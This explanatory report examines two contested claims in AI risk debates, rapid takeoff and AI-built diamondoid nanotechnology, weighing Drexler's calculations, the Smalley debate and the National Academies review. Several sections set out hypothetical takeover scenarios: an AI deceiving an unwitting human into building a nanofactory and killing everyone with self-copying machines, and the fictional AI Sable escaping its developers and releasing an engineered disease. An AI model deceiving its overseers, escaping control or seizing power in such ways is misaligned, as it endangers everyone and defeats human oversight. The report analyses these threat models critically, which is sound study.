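# Diamondoid nanotechnology and rapid takeoff as contested claims about AI

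## What the two claims say

Rapid takeoff is the claim that an AI of roughly human ability could come to far exceed every human expert within months or less by improving itself or designing its successors. In arguments about AI, diamondoid nanotechnology is the claim that such an AI could design and build microscopic machines of diamond-like material and use them to gain power over the physical world. Either claim could be true while the other is false, but people usually hear them together because Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on AI risk, has long told them as a single story, in which an AI surpasses its makers and then orders by mail the molecules it needs to start building.

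### Superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Writers differ on how large the gap must be. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) collects some of their thresholds. David Chalmers describes a machine at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse, while Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel set their minimum at a hundred to a thousand times the human level.

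I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked on Alan Turing's code-breaking team in the Second World War, gave the best-known account of how such a machine might come about. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, also cited as 1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

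Later writers call the mechanism recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that makes better AI, which then does that research better. This only requires AI systems to do the work that produces the next generation, not to rewrite their own code while running. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement strong enough that AI progress keeps accelerating, and a software intelligence explosion is one that better algorithms alone could drive, with a fixed stock of chips. Good does not say in his passage how long any of this would take, and most of the later argument is about that.

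### Molecular nanotechnology

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed technology that would build complex products, including copies of its own machinery, by placing molecules precisely. Its central operation is mechanosynthesis, making chemical bonds by mechanically positioning reactive atoms or molecules. In ordinary chemistry, by contrast, molecules drift in a liquid or gas and react when they happen to collide in the right way.

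The Nanofactory Collaboration, a loose group of researchers that grew out of work by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle in 2000, describes the cycle as follows. A tool approaches the surface of a workpiece, adds or removes one or more atoms, then withdraws and picks up a fresh load. This repeats until the part is complete, with each atom where the design specifies. Most proposals put the operation in an ultra-high vacuum, where few stray molecules can interfere.

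A nanofactory, which nobody has built, is a proposed system of such machines that would make products, including another nanofactory, from simple feedstock. The Collaboration envisions one that might fit on a desk and run on natural gas, propane or acetylene, with electricity and cooling. It says engineers would need to master mechanosynthesis of diamond, automatic assembly of the parts into motors, arms and computers, the running of millions of assembly lines in parallel, and the design and simulation of the machines. Each of the medical robots it hopes to make would measure about a thousandth of a millimetre and contain many billions of atoms, and a useful output would be billions or trillions of robots.

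The engineer K. Eric Drexler brought the idea to a wide public in *Engines of creation* (1986). Six years later, his *Nanosystems* gave it a technical form, with chapters on heat vibration, placement errors and energy loss, followed by designs for bearings, gears, mechanical computers and a complete manufacturing system. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a later survey of self-copying machinery, summarises the paper design for that system, in which ten stages of progressively larger machines would turn a solution of small organic molecules into an object of about one kilogram, some 20 centimetres across, in about an hour.

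### The two meanings of "diamondoid"

In chemistry, "diamondoid" refers to a real family of cage-shaped hydrocarbons. The smallest, adamantane, has ten carbon atoms arranged as in a fragment of diamond, with hydrogen atoms around the outside.

Proponents of nanotechnology use "diamondoid" for a class of building materials. The Nanofactory Collaboration includes diamond and any stiff, strongly bonded solid that resembles it in strength or chemical inertness, such as carbon nanotubes, silicon carbide, boron nitride and even sapphire, which contains no carbon. Nanotechnology Now's *Nanotechnology Glossary* has a similarly broad definition based on dense three-dimensional networks of bonds. In the talk abstract *Design of Diamondoid Nanomachines*, Drexler reported reasons for favouring diamondoid materials with many atoms other than carbon.

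These materials are all attractive because they are stiff. Heat makes atoms jiggle constantly, and an arm that has to hold a molecule in position must stay still despite that motion. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* gives this as the reason for choosing diamond, whose light carbon atoms each form strong bonds with up to four neighbours.

Confusing the two senses can lead to opposite mistakes. Someone who looks the word up and finds adamantane may conclude that diamondoid technology already exists in some early form, but the existence of small cage molecules is not evidence that anyone can assemble a gearbox. An objection to machines of pure diamond (which is brittle, as the Collaboration itself points out) may not apply to a proposal that calls for sapphire or a composite. In the dispute over AI, the word nearly always has the broad, engineering sense.

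### How the ideas came together

Writers linked AI and molecular machines before Yudkowsky wrote about either. Drexler's 1986 book forecast advances in both, with tiny mechanisms controlled by microscopic computers. In October 1987, an editorial in a home-computer magazine, COMPUTE! (1987), urged readers to watch for a time when artificial thinking would be too deep and fast for people to understand and invisible machines could transform a solar system in days.

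Good's argument ends with a machine that thinks, and leaves open how its thinking would turn into control over matter. Drexler had designed machines that nobody knew how to build. Yudkowsky connected the two ideas by having a superintelligence build Drexler's machines, which seems to fill both gaps. How well it fills them is a separate question, and the plausibility of the combined story should not count as evidence for either claim.

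### Fast and slow takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff happens too quickly for society to adapt along the way, but authors disagree widely about how long "fast" is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* set much of the vocabulary, used "fast" for minutes to days, "moderate" for months or years, and "slow" for decades or centuries. Yudkowsky, in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, expected takeoff to last between a few hours and a few years, according to the essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

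Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote the definition that has caused the most trouble. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) wanted to distinguish a sudden breakthrough by a small group from a continuous acceleration, using a test that economists could check. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. For comparison, world output in the early 2020s was doubling about every 25 years. The test concerns only the order of the two doublings, so a slow takeoff does not have to last any particular length of time.

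A worked case shows what follows from this. In the discussion around *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one contributor proposed a simple model in which AI output adds to human output and triples every year. Let human output grow by 3 percent a year, and let AI start at about 1 percent of the total:

| End of year | Human output | AI output | World output | Growth over the year |
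|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | |
| 1 | 103 | 4 | 107 | 6% |
| 2 | 106 | 13 | 119 | 11% |
| 3 | 109 | 38 | 147 | 24% |
| 4 | 113 | 113 | 226 | 54% |
| 5 | 116 | 340 | 456 | 102% |

Suppose AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it during years four and five. World output more than doubles over the first four years and does not double within a single year until year five, so this takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition. But during years four and five, the world economy triples, and AI goes from producing a third as much as humans to producing three times as much. A two-year transition is moderate on Bostrom's scale and very fast by everyday standards.

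The verdict depends on the growth rate. If AI output grew tenfold each year, the first one-year doubling of world output would begin when AI produced only about an eighth as much as humans. No four-year doubling would have come before it, so the takeoff would count as "fast" under Christiano's test.

Real forecasts run into the same problem. Tom Davidson, who built a detailed economic model of takeoff, expected about three years between AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within a further year. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* notes that people had been calling this sort of scenario slow, and that Davidson thinks the name is wrong. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Raemon argues that a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than an abrupt one, because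 AI contributes to AI research throughout instead of only near the end. Raemon would prefer the terms "smooth" and "sharp". The older terms have stuck, so this report uses "slow takeoff" in Christiano's sense, but it is worth checking what other writers mean by "slow" when they don't define it.

Kokotajlo, working for the research group AI Impacts, applied the same four-to-one ratio to estimates of world output since prehistory. He looked for doublings that were not preceded by another doubling taking at most four times as long, and found two apparent cases. One was the thousand years after 4000 BC. The other, based on very sparse records, was the six thousand years before that, around the start of farming. The Industrial Revolution does not qualify. A fast takeoff in this sense would therefore be very unusual, though the record contains too few large accelerations to be much evidence about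 whether AI would produce another.

In his 2021 exchange with Christiano about what the economy would look like just before the end of takeoff, Yudkowsky expected growth of about 5 percent a year until everyone suddenly dies, with no period of spectacular growth first. He argued that world output tends to stay on its trend, but that "an AGI building a nanosystem can go off that track" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with human-like breadth of ability). The nanotechnology claim supports his view of takeoff by giving AI a way to change the physical world without first going through factories, regulators and markets, where the change would show up in output figures.

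### Where each claim can fail

Someone can accept part of either claim and reject the rest, and much of the misunderstanding in this debate arises because people differ in how much they accept.

Physics may rule out diamondoid machines, because heat, friction or unwanted reactions would wreck parts so small. Most of *Nanosystems* argues otherwise. But even if such machines would work, it may be impossible to build them starting from present tools. The Nanofactory Collaboration's factory would consist of the same kind of diamondoid parts that it makes, which leaves open how the first parts would be made. In the book's last two chapters, Drexler describes possible routes that start with proteins and other large molecules in solution and end with diamondoid materials. The Collaboration dates the first comprehensive description of an experimental path to a working nanofactory to 2025, more than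 thirty years after the book. It also quotes a 2006 review for the US National Academies whose committee knew of theoretical calculations but of no experimental results that would support a reliable prediction of feasibility. The committee recommended doing the experiments. People on both sides have tended to read more into this than a finding that evidence was missing.

If a route to diamondoid nanotechnology exists, human laboratories might need fifty years to follow it. Whether an AI could do the same work in weeks depends on how much of it is thinking and how much is waiting for experiments to finish. The AI would also have to use what it built without being stopped. Machines that an AI developed quickly, but in the open and under its owners' control, would be an enormous industrial development but would not by themselves give the AI power over anyone.

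Each of these four steps depends on the ones before it, so doubts about them compound. Someone who gives each step a 70 percent chance if the earlier ones hold is giving all four together a chance of about 24 percent. This figure applies only to diamondoid machines, and an AI that failed to build them might find something else.

The takeoff claim also combines several claims. The first is that AI can do AI research, which includes choosing what to try next as well as writing code. The second is that this would speed up progress. It might not, because a laboratory with a thousand tireless programmers could still be held up by a shortage of computing time. The third is that the speed-up would compound, meaning that each improvement would make the next one come sooner, by enough to outweigh any increase in the difficulty of the problems. A one-time doubling of research speed would make progress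 faster without causing an explosion.

Exponential growth can be slow. Thorstad calculates how long a thousandfold increase in intelligence would take, setting aside what unit would measure it. At 2 percent a year, it would take almost 350 years. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take about twenty, since a thousandfold increase is about ten doublings. In both cases, each doubling takes the same time. To get such an increase within months, writers usually assume hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last and the quantity becomes infinite at a finite date. In a model of Bostrom's that Thorstad cites, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the practical question is how far growth would follow such a curve before levelling off.

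The two claims are largely independent. Building diamondoid machines quickly requires a very capable AI, but the chemistry is the same whether that AI arrived in a month or after thirty years of gradual progress. Any computers a nanofactory produced would add hardware to a takeoff already under way, but a software intelligence explosion would not need them.

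## The case that a superintelligence could build molecular machines

In 1981, Drexler proposed that people who learned to design protein molecules could use them to build machinery that positions reactive groups of atoms precisely. He worked out the physics at much greater length in *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), his doctoral thesis at MIT under the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and in *Nanosystems* the following year. The book is mostly about finished machines rather than how to build the first ones, which matters for later arguments that rely on it.

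### Why stiffness matters

If heat makes the arm holding a reactive molecule move by more than about the length of a chemical bond, the molecule may react in the wrong place.

The simplest way to estimate the problem is to treat the arm as a spring. Its stiffness, *k*, is the force it takes to push the tip a given distance out of position, in newtons per metre. Heat gives any such spring the same average energy at a given temperature, so a stiffer one moves less:

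σ = √(k_B T / k)

Here σ is the typical displacement of the tip, T is the absolute temperature, and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Suppose the tip has to stay within 0.1 nanometres of its target along one direction (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and the bonds in diamond are about 0.15 nanometres long). At room temperature the formula gives:

| Stiffness (newtons per metre) | Typical displacement (nanometres) | Chance of being more than 0.1 nanometres off |
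|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 62% |
| 1 | 0.064 | 12% |
| 10 | 0.020 | 9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 14 | 0.017 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 27 | 0.012 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

As the arm gets stiffer, its typical displacement shrinks slowly, but the chance of a serious miss falls much faster. Raising the stiffness from 14 to 27 newtons per metre cuts that chance by a factor of about nine million. In an interview that the US grant-maker Open Philanthropy published as *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), Drexler accepted that a device made of biological molecules would be too floppy to position small molecules accurately. He thought it might achieve a resolution of about a nanometre.

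The accuracy the arm needs depends on what it is building. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives specifications for a minimal assembler from Drexler's book, with about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms in a volume a ten-thousandth of a millimetre across. It could tolerate one error in 100 million operations. At one operation per atom, about four in five copies would have no errors. The target for more mature systems would be one error in 10¹⁵. Even at that rate, a kilogram of carbon, which contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, would have tens of billions of atoms out of place. Large products would therefore need spare parts and designs that keep working when some components fail, which is why Drexler covers redundancy in the book.

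Thermal vibration is only part of the problem. An arm can hold a molecule in exactly the right place and still fail if the molecule reacts with the wrong neighbour or the surface rearranges. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, attacked Drexler's proposals largely on chemical grounds.

### The speeds and strengths Drexler calculated

Small machines can work at a very high rate without moving fast, because everything in them travels only a short distance. Drexler's example in the 2015 interview is a conveyor that carries molecules spaced a nanometre apart at 10 centimetres per second. It would bring 100 million of them per second to the point where they react.

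A separate review of the field by Open Philanthropy reproduces the list of capabilities from *Nanosystems*. Each device would carry out more than a million bond-making operations per second. Components would have tensile strengths above 50 gigapascals, more than ten times that of very strong steel, and computers would perform 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt.

The last figure on the list matters most for the AI argument, because it implies that production systems could double their own stock in under 10,000 seconds, or about two and three-quarter hours. A one-kilogram factory doubling at that rate would become a million tonnes of factories in about three and a half days. Energy, raw materials and cooling would run short well before then, so this calculation is not a forecast, but it explains why an AI with one working nanofactory might not need to take over anyone else's industry.

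It is unclear how much confidence these numbers deserve. Open Philanthropy's staff wrote that they did not fully understand the significance, "or even the meaning", of many of them. The five people they consulted generally thought some form of the technology was feasible in principle, but two of them were Drexler and Chris Phoenix, both prominent proponents. The staff found no generally accepted proof or refutation, and noted that the National Academies committee, which declined to rely on Drexler's calculations as predictions, did not identify specific errors in them. The physical case has therefore received some scrutiny without being refuted, but few people have examined it in the detail it would need.

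### The living cell as proof

Life is better evidence for the proponents' case than any calculation. Zyvex, a company founded to develop molecular nanotechnology, describes it as empirical proof that molecular machines work. Every cell contains ribosomes, which read genetic instructions and link amino acids into proteins, including the proteins that go into more ribosomes. A bacterium such as *E. coli* can copy itself in about twenty minutes, roughly an eighth of the doubling time in Drexler's list. Algae copy themselves using sunlight, water, air and a few minerals. Evolution produced all this without foresight, so it would be odd if deliberate design could never match it.

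Living cells show that self-copying molecular machinery is possible. There is also some reason to expect that better machinery is possible, since evolution can only modify what already exists and has worked without most of the materials engineers use.

But cells don't show that Drexler's machines would work, because cells are soft and wet. Most of their molecules get around by Brownian motion, the random jostling of particles in a liquid. Drexler explained in the interview that a solvent carries molecules to their destinations without transport machinery and turns them in every direction until they happen to fit. A dry factory, working in a vacuum, would need mechanisms for both jobs, so he recommended using solvents for as long as possible. He said that he had not written extensively about the transition away from them.

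The final chapter of Drexler's book gives a rough order of development, which he found by working backwards from the goal. The first step is to make building blocks that assemble themselves in solution. These form simple machines that work in liquid, which then build machines with a sealed, inert interior where more reactive chemistry is possible. Diamondoid parts become available at that stage, and large manufacturing systems follow. The physicist Richard Jones, whom Open Philanthropy also interviewed, doubted that anyone could get from the soft machines that work in liquid to the hard diamondoid ones.

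Drexler said in the interview that at the soft end of this sequence, fabrication is relatively simple and design is difficult, while at the hard end, design is simple but nobody can yet fabricate anything. If he is right, the main obstacle to the first step today is a shortage of good designs, which a superintelligence should be able to supply. Each generation of machines would then provide the fabrication ability that the next one needs. I suspect many people who find Yudkowsky's scenario plausible have something like this picture in mind, even if they have never read Drexler.

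### Yudkowsky's scenario

Yudkowsky's scenario follows much the same order. In a version he was already using more than a decade ago, a superintelligence looks for the fastest way to gain power over the physical world. It works out how to design proteins and obtains a batch that forms a first generation of molecular machinery. That generation builds a stronger one, and so on until the AI has diamondoid machines. The scenario ends there because the AI no longer needs money or human cooperation and can rearrange matter as it likes.

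The best-known version, in Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, has fewer stages. Proteins form a first nanofactory, with help from a person who does not know that an AI is involved. The nanofactory builds "diamondoid bacteria", which copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air, spread around the world and kill everyone at once. Yudkowsky calls this his "lower-bound model" of how a powerful AI could kill people, and he expects a superintelligence to think of something better.

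The diamondoid bacteria would have to do more than the nanofactory, Drexler's central design, which receives prepared feedstock and power and keeps its reactive parts in a clean, sealed space. A machine in the open air would have to collect its own energy, sort its own raw materials and survive contact with oxygen, water and dirt. Algae do this, but they are made of the soft materials that the diamondoid machine is supposed to surpass. The scenario combines the material strength in Drexler's calculations with the self-sufficiency of living things, but neither source demonstrates the two together.

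Yudkowsky also thinks, as he writes in the essay, that the first people to control a very capable AI would need to use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. To illustrate how much power that would take, he imagines nanomachines that destroy the world's advanced AI chips, though he says he does not recommend it. He argues that an AI able to do this could also kill everyone, so its makers could not rely on its being too weak to do harm.

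He concedes in the same essay that nobody could train an AI to build nanotechnology by letting it fail a million times, because the attempts would cost too much. The AI would have to carry over abilities it had learned elsewhere. He thinks it could, partly because an ideal reasoner needs surprisingly little evidence. A yes-or-no observation can at best rule out half of the possibilities, so twenty perfectly chosen ones could pick out a single hypothesis from about a million. This calculation doesn't account for how long the observations take to make.

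### The lower-bound argument

Stated as an argument, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Physical law permits molecular machines that copy themselves and outperform living cells in ways that would give whoever controls them enormous power.
2. Some sequence of steps leads from today's laboratories to those machines.
3. A superintelligence could find such a sequence and complete it quickly, before anyone stopped it.
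4. A superintelligence would choose the best plan it could find, so it would do at least as well as any workable plan that humans have already described.
5. Therefore, a superintelligence could gain at least as much power as the scenario describes, whether or not it used diamondoid machines.

Almost by definition, a better planner does at least as well as a worse one with the same options. But the worse planner's plan sets a minimum for what the better one can achieve only if the plan would work. A chess beginner who writes down a forced checkmate has shown what a grandmaster can achieve from that position, but one who writes "attack the king and win" has not, however strong the grandmaster is. Yudkowsky's plan falls between the two, because Drexler analysed the final machines in considerable detail, while the machines needed to build them are described mostly by what they would have to do.

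The case therefore depends on the claim that a superintelligence could develop these machines quickly and without interference. Drexler's calculations in *Nanosystems* don't establish this, because they concern the performance of finished machines. Living cells don't establish it either, since they took billions of years to evolve.

Defenders support the claim with general arguments about how far AI could surpass human scientists. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a 2023 forum post, points out that evolution never selected people for skill at physics or chemistry, and that human working memory is tiny, while an AI might see connections among thousands of mathematical structures at once. The post also cites Go, where AI went from losing to professionals to beating the best of them within about a year, though it notes that a Go program only has to reason about positions on a board. These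 are good reasons to expect AI to become better than people at science, but weaker reasons to expect a particular engineering project to take weeks.

Another defence is that the AI needs only one plan to work. If it had ten independent routes to power, each with a 10 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 65 percent. So a flaw in the diamondoid bacteria scenario does not refute Yudkowsky's conclusion. But the calculation assumes that the routes are independent. If all ten involve inventing an unfamiliar technology with little experimentation, and that turns out to be impossible, they all fail.

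A critic can reject the diamondoid scenario by refuting any one of the first three premises. To reject the broader conclusion, they have to argue that a superintelligence would lack any quick route to decisive power, including routes that use existing technology. Many exchanges on the subject go badly because one side is arguing about the diamondoid scenario and the other about the broader conclusion.

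### A shift away from diamondoid

Writers who share Yudkowsky's conclusion now rely less on diamondoid machines. The 2023 post, presented as a shorter statement of the worries in *AGI Ruin*, mentions nanotechnology only in passing and uses a fast computer emulation of a human brain as its main example of a dangerously ambitious project.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a similar change in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book's fictional scenario follows an AI called Sable, which escapes its developers, acquires money and human helpers, and releases an engineered disease. Sable gains the upper hand without diamondoid machines. Yudkowsky and Soares still expect a superintelligence to build molecular machinery far better than biology's, but most of the story does not depend on that expectation.

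### Drexler's later views

Drexler has never withdrawn his claims about what molecular manufacturing could do, but he has spent much of his later career separating them from the picture of tiny self-copying robots that his first book made famous. He told Open Philanthropy that his proposals did not include a "universal assembler" able to make any object. Even a self-copying nanofactory, he said, would be industrial equipment, limited to the products its programming language could specify. He suggested that designers could exclude weapons from those products.

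He also told Open Philanthropy that "grey goo", in which self-copying machines consume the natural world, could not happen by accident because someone would have to design the machines to do it. He and Phoenix considered such machines physically possible but thought other dangers, such as cheap mass-produced weapons, were likely to come first. The need for deliberate design eases worries about careless engineers much more than worries about a hostile superintelligence, which might build such machines on purpose.

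Drexler said in 2015 that he did not expect nanofactories within ten years, though a well-organised effort might achieve them. The people Open Philanthropy interviewed thought a close observer of the field would be very unlikely to be surprised by a sudden jump in dangerous capabilities, unless there was a secret crash programme. They were thinking of research at a human pace, so Yudkowsky could accept their judgment and still expect an AI to surprise everyone.

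Drexler and Yudkowsky's main disagreement about AI is over what form it will take. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argued that very advanced AI could arrive as a large collection of services, each built for a bounded task, rather than as a single agent with its own goals. Such services could dramatically speed up AI research by automating it, without any one system improving itself. People could also use them to design molecular machines, with separate systems proposing designs, checking them and looking for dangers. On his account, AI could therefore be capable of designing a nanofactory without any system having its own goal of building one. He did not claim this would be safe by default, since people could misuse the services or assemble them into something more like an agent.

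## The case against diamondoid machines

Critics of molecular nanotechnology question whether anyone could build molecular machines out of diamond-like solids, and whether such machines would do better than cells. Few of them deny that molecular machines are possible, since every living cell is full of them.

### Smalley and Drexler

Smalley had spent a decade pressing for a national nanotechnology research programme, and he told Drexler that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had led him into the field. But in his September 2001 Scientific American article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, he wrote that Drexler's tiny robots would "never" arrive.

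Smalley argued that the electrons holding an atom in place respond to every other atom nearby, so a machine that inserts a new atom must also control its neighbours. He assumed this would take a separate manipulator for each atom. By his count, an ordinary reaction involves five to fifteen atoms, all within about a nanometre. Manipulators are also made of atoms, so that many would not fit, which he called the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which a manipulator's own atoms bond to the atom it carries and often keep it from letting go in the right place. Finney (2001), who posted extracts from Smalley's article to a mailing list, said it offered little new to people who already knew his criticisms.

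Freitas and Merkle answered both points in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. Many reactions involve only two reactants. If one sits on a surface, a single tip can bring the other to it, and the remaining atoms stay in place because they are already bonded to their neighbours. If the space around the tip is still too cramped, ordinary chemistry could make blocks of 10 to 100 atoms in bulk, and the machine would only have to join them. The ribosome works roughly like this. It joins whole amino acids without handling single atoms, and it releases the product.

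*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), published in Chemical & Engineering News, introduces four letters in which the two men argued directly. Drexler complained that Smalley had attacked a machine nobody had proposed. He said his assemblers would position reactive molecules and, "like enzymes and ribosomes", neither had nor needed fingers to manipulate individual atoms.

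One of Drexler's proposed reactions, which the magazine illustrated, shows how a tool could release the material it carries. The tool holds a small carbon group by a double bond, made up of a strong "sigma" bond and a weaker "pi" bond. It pushes the group into a strained spot on the workpiece, where new bonds form. The tool then twists by 90 degrees to break the pi bond and pulls away to break the sigma bond. This works if the group is now bound more strongly to the workpiece than to the tool. Stickiness therefore limits which reactions a designer can use, but Smalley's article did not show that it rules out all of them.

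Smalley made a stronger argument in his reply. He agreed that an assembler could do precise chemistry if it used something like an enzyme. But enzymes work in water, he argued, so they cannot build anything that water destroys. Living things have never made a crystal of silicon, or steel, copper, aluminium or titanium. Either Drexler's robot was a water-based organism with an organism's limits, or it relied on a dry chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries", and Smalley asked him to describe that chemistry.

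Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes or living cells. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring reactants together, an approach he called machine-phase chemistry. Chemical groups fixed beside the reaction site could serve some of the functions of a solvent or a catalyst. Most side reactions would not happen because the molecules involved would never come into contact. Drexler thought well-chosen reactions could run at about a million steps per second, as reliably as a computer's digital switches. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer would choose other conditions or aim for a different product.

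Smalley thought this conceded too much. He wrote that pushing two molecules together will usually cause a reaction, but usually not the one you want. The atoms have to pass through a particular sequence of arrangements, and an arm that moves in a few directions has only a little control over that sequence. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably. He then accused Drexler and the people around him of scaring children.

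Drexler and Smalley's real disagreement was over how many reactions a mechanical arm could reliably drive, and neither man settled it. A self-copying factory needs enough of these reactions to make every part of itself, including fresh tool tips. Drexler pointed out that chemists already make an enormous variety of structures in liquids and vapours, but that doesn't show how many of those reactions an arm could drive. He referred readers to *Nanosystems* for the details. Smalley gave good reasons to expect difficulty, but he had claimed impossibility, and he argued for that mostly by extrapolating from known enzymes. He also treated Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as an implicit admission of defeat. Drexler had outlined a sequence of stages, though without the chemistry for the later ones.

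Proponents generally thought Drexler had won. KurzweilAI's *CRN analyzes Drexler-Smalley debate* (2003) reports that Chris Phoenix's group, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, concluded that Smalley had failed to show why the technology could not work. The magazine later printed eight readers' letters. In the Foresight Institute's *Letters about Drexler/Smalley debate*, Merkle counted five in support, one clearly opposed and two that seemed sceptical. Both assessments come from committed advocates, and letters to a magazine are a poor sample of chemists' views.

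Freitas and Merkle also argued that the burden of proof is uneven, since one workable design shows that a thing is possible, whereas proving it impossible means ruling out every design. This is a good reply to the claim that diamondoid machines can never be built, but it gives little reason to expect that they will be. In the same passage of *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, they noted that 45 years separated the first hand-operated mechanical replicator from the first automatic one. The same interval, counted from when biologists first assembled amoebas by hand from parts, suggested that the first molecular assembler or nanofactory would arrive between 2015 and 2019. None was built in those years or has been since. Freitas and Merkle did say that the schedule depended more on budgets than on technical difficulty, so the missed date is better evidence that they were too optimistic than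 that the machines are physically impossible.

### What the National Academies concluded

In a 2003 law, the US Congress asked for a study of whether molecular self-assembly could be used to manufacture materials and devices. In self-assembly, molecules in a fluid collide until they settle into a stable arrangement. The National Research Council answered in *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of its review of the national nanotechnology programme. The committee found self-assembly feasible for materials and moderately complex devices, then considered the harder question of complex systems that need molecular precision throughout.

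Simple self-assembly fails for large structures because it cannot correct mistakes. If each part has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going in wrongly, a structure with 55 parts, about the number of proteins in a bacterial ribosome, will be perfect about 95 percent of the time. A structure with 10,000 parts will be perfect less than once in 20,000 attempts. Factories and cells both reduce errors by checking and sorting as they go. Drexler's machines would also restrict how parts can move, so that fewer errors occur.

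The committee found these proposals difficult to evaluate because experiments were lacking. To make large objects, the machinery would need a very low error rate, a very high speed and near-perfect energy efficiency. Drexler had given technical arguments for all three, and the committee accepted that they drew on established science. But the structures might be easy to build only with tools that did not yet exist. A computer model can show that a structure would be stable once built without showing how to build it. The committee was undecided, and compared the work both to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on exploring space with rockets and to studies of space elevators.

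The committee would not predict the error rates, speed or efficiency of such systems, or the range of chemical reactions they could carry out. Smalley had listed the same issues. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, was fairly pleased with the call for experiments, and its *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* described the result as quite good compared with earlier reports from Washington.

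### Are proteins weak?

Yudkowsky argues separately that something much better than biology must be possible. He has said in several versions over more than fifteen years, including in a TED talk, that weak van der Waals forces, a kind of "static cling", hold proteins together, and that strong covalent bonds could hold them instead. He has recently preferred the term "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" leads people to object that nobody knows how to assemble diamond atom by atom.

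The argument depends on how much stronger some bonds are than others. Chemists measure a bond's strength by the energy needed to break one mole of such bonds, about 6 × 10²³, and give it in kilojoules per mole. For comparison, thermal energy at room temperature is about 2.5 kilojoules per mole.

| Attraction | How it arises | Typical energy (kJ per mole) | Multiple of thermal energy |
|---|---|---|---|
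| Van der Waals | Brief shifts of charge in neighbouring atoms | 0.4 to 4 | 0.2 to 1.6 |
| Hydrogen bond | A slightly positive hydrogen atom attracts a slightly negative atom nearby | About 10 | About 4 |
| Ionic | Opposite charges attract | 170 to 1,500 | 70 to 600 |
| Covalent (carbon to carbon) | Two atoms share electrons | About 350 | About 140 |

The chance that heat supplies an energy *E* at a given moment is roughly e^(−E/RT), where RT is the thermal energy. The chance that it supplies enough to break a hydrogen bond is a little under 2 percent, and since molecules collide billions of times a second, single hydrogen bonds break constantly. For a carbon-carbon bond, the chance is about one in 10⁶¹.

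The pseudonymous physicist titotal, who simulates crystals for a living, objected in *why yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents* that proteins are full of covalent bonds. Every link in a protein's chain of amino acids is covalent. When the chain folds, hydrogen bonds hold its backbone in sheets and coils, and many attractions, including covalent links between sulphur atoms, help determine the final shape. In one typical sheet, titotal counted about 90 percent covalent bonds and 10 percent hydrogen bonds. Bacteria are therefore already covalently bonded, and titotal worried that phrases like Yudkowsky's would drive away readers who know any chemistry.

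Yudkowsky replied in the comments that a structure is only as strong as its weakest joint, so steel beams held together with sticky tape are only as strong as the tape. He said he knew that the chain was covalent and was explaining to a general audience why flesh is easier to cut than diamond. He conceded that bone contains ionic bonds about as strong as the bonds in diamond, and that its relative weakness therefore has more to do with irregularities and fault lines. Later in the discussion he agreed to stop saying that biology "sticks to" ionic bonds and static cling, because lignin in wood is a counterexample.

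Counting bonds doesn't settle the matter in titotal's favour either. An organic chemist who broadly agreed with titotal pointed out that many weak attractions can add up to more than one strong one. Breaking forty hydrogen bonds along a fibre at once, at 10 kilojoules per mole each, takes more energy than breaking the covalent bond that holds the fibre's chain together. This is partly why collagen and Kevlar are tough. But a computational protein engineer thought "static cling" was a good analogy for how proteins behave. The engineer expected a molecule whose folded shape depended entirely on covalent bonds to keep working over a much wider range of temperatures and in many more solvents.

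Yudkowsky's wording was wrong, but he had a point about folded shapes. Cooking an egg ruins the folds in its proteins while leaving the chains mostly intact, and folds matter for a machine that has to hold its shape.

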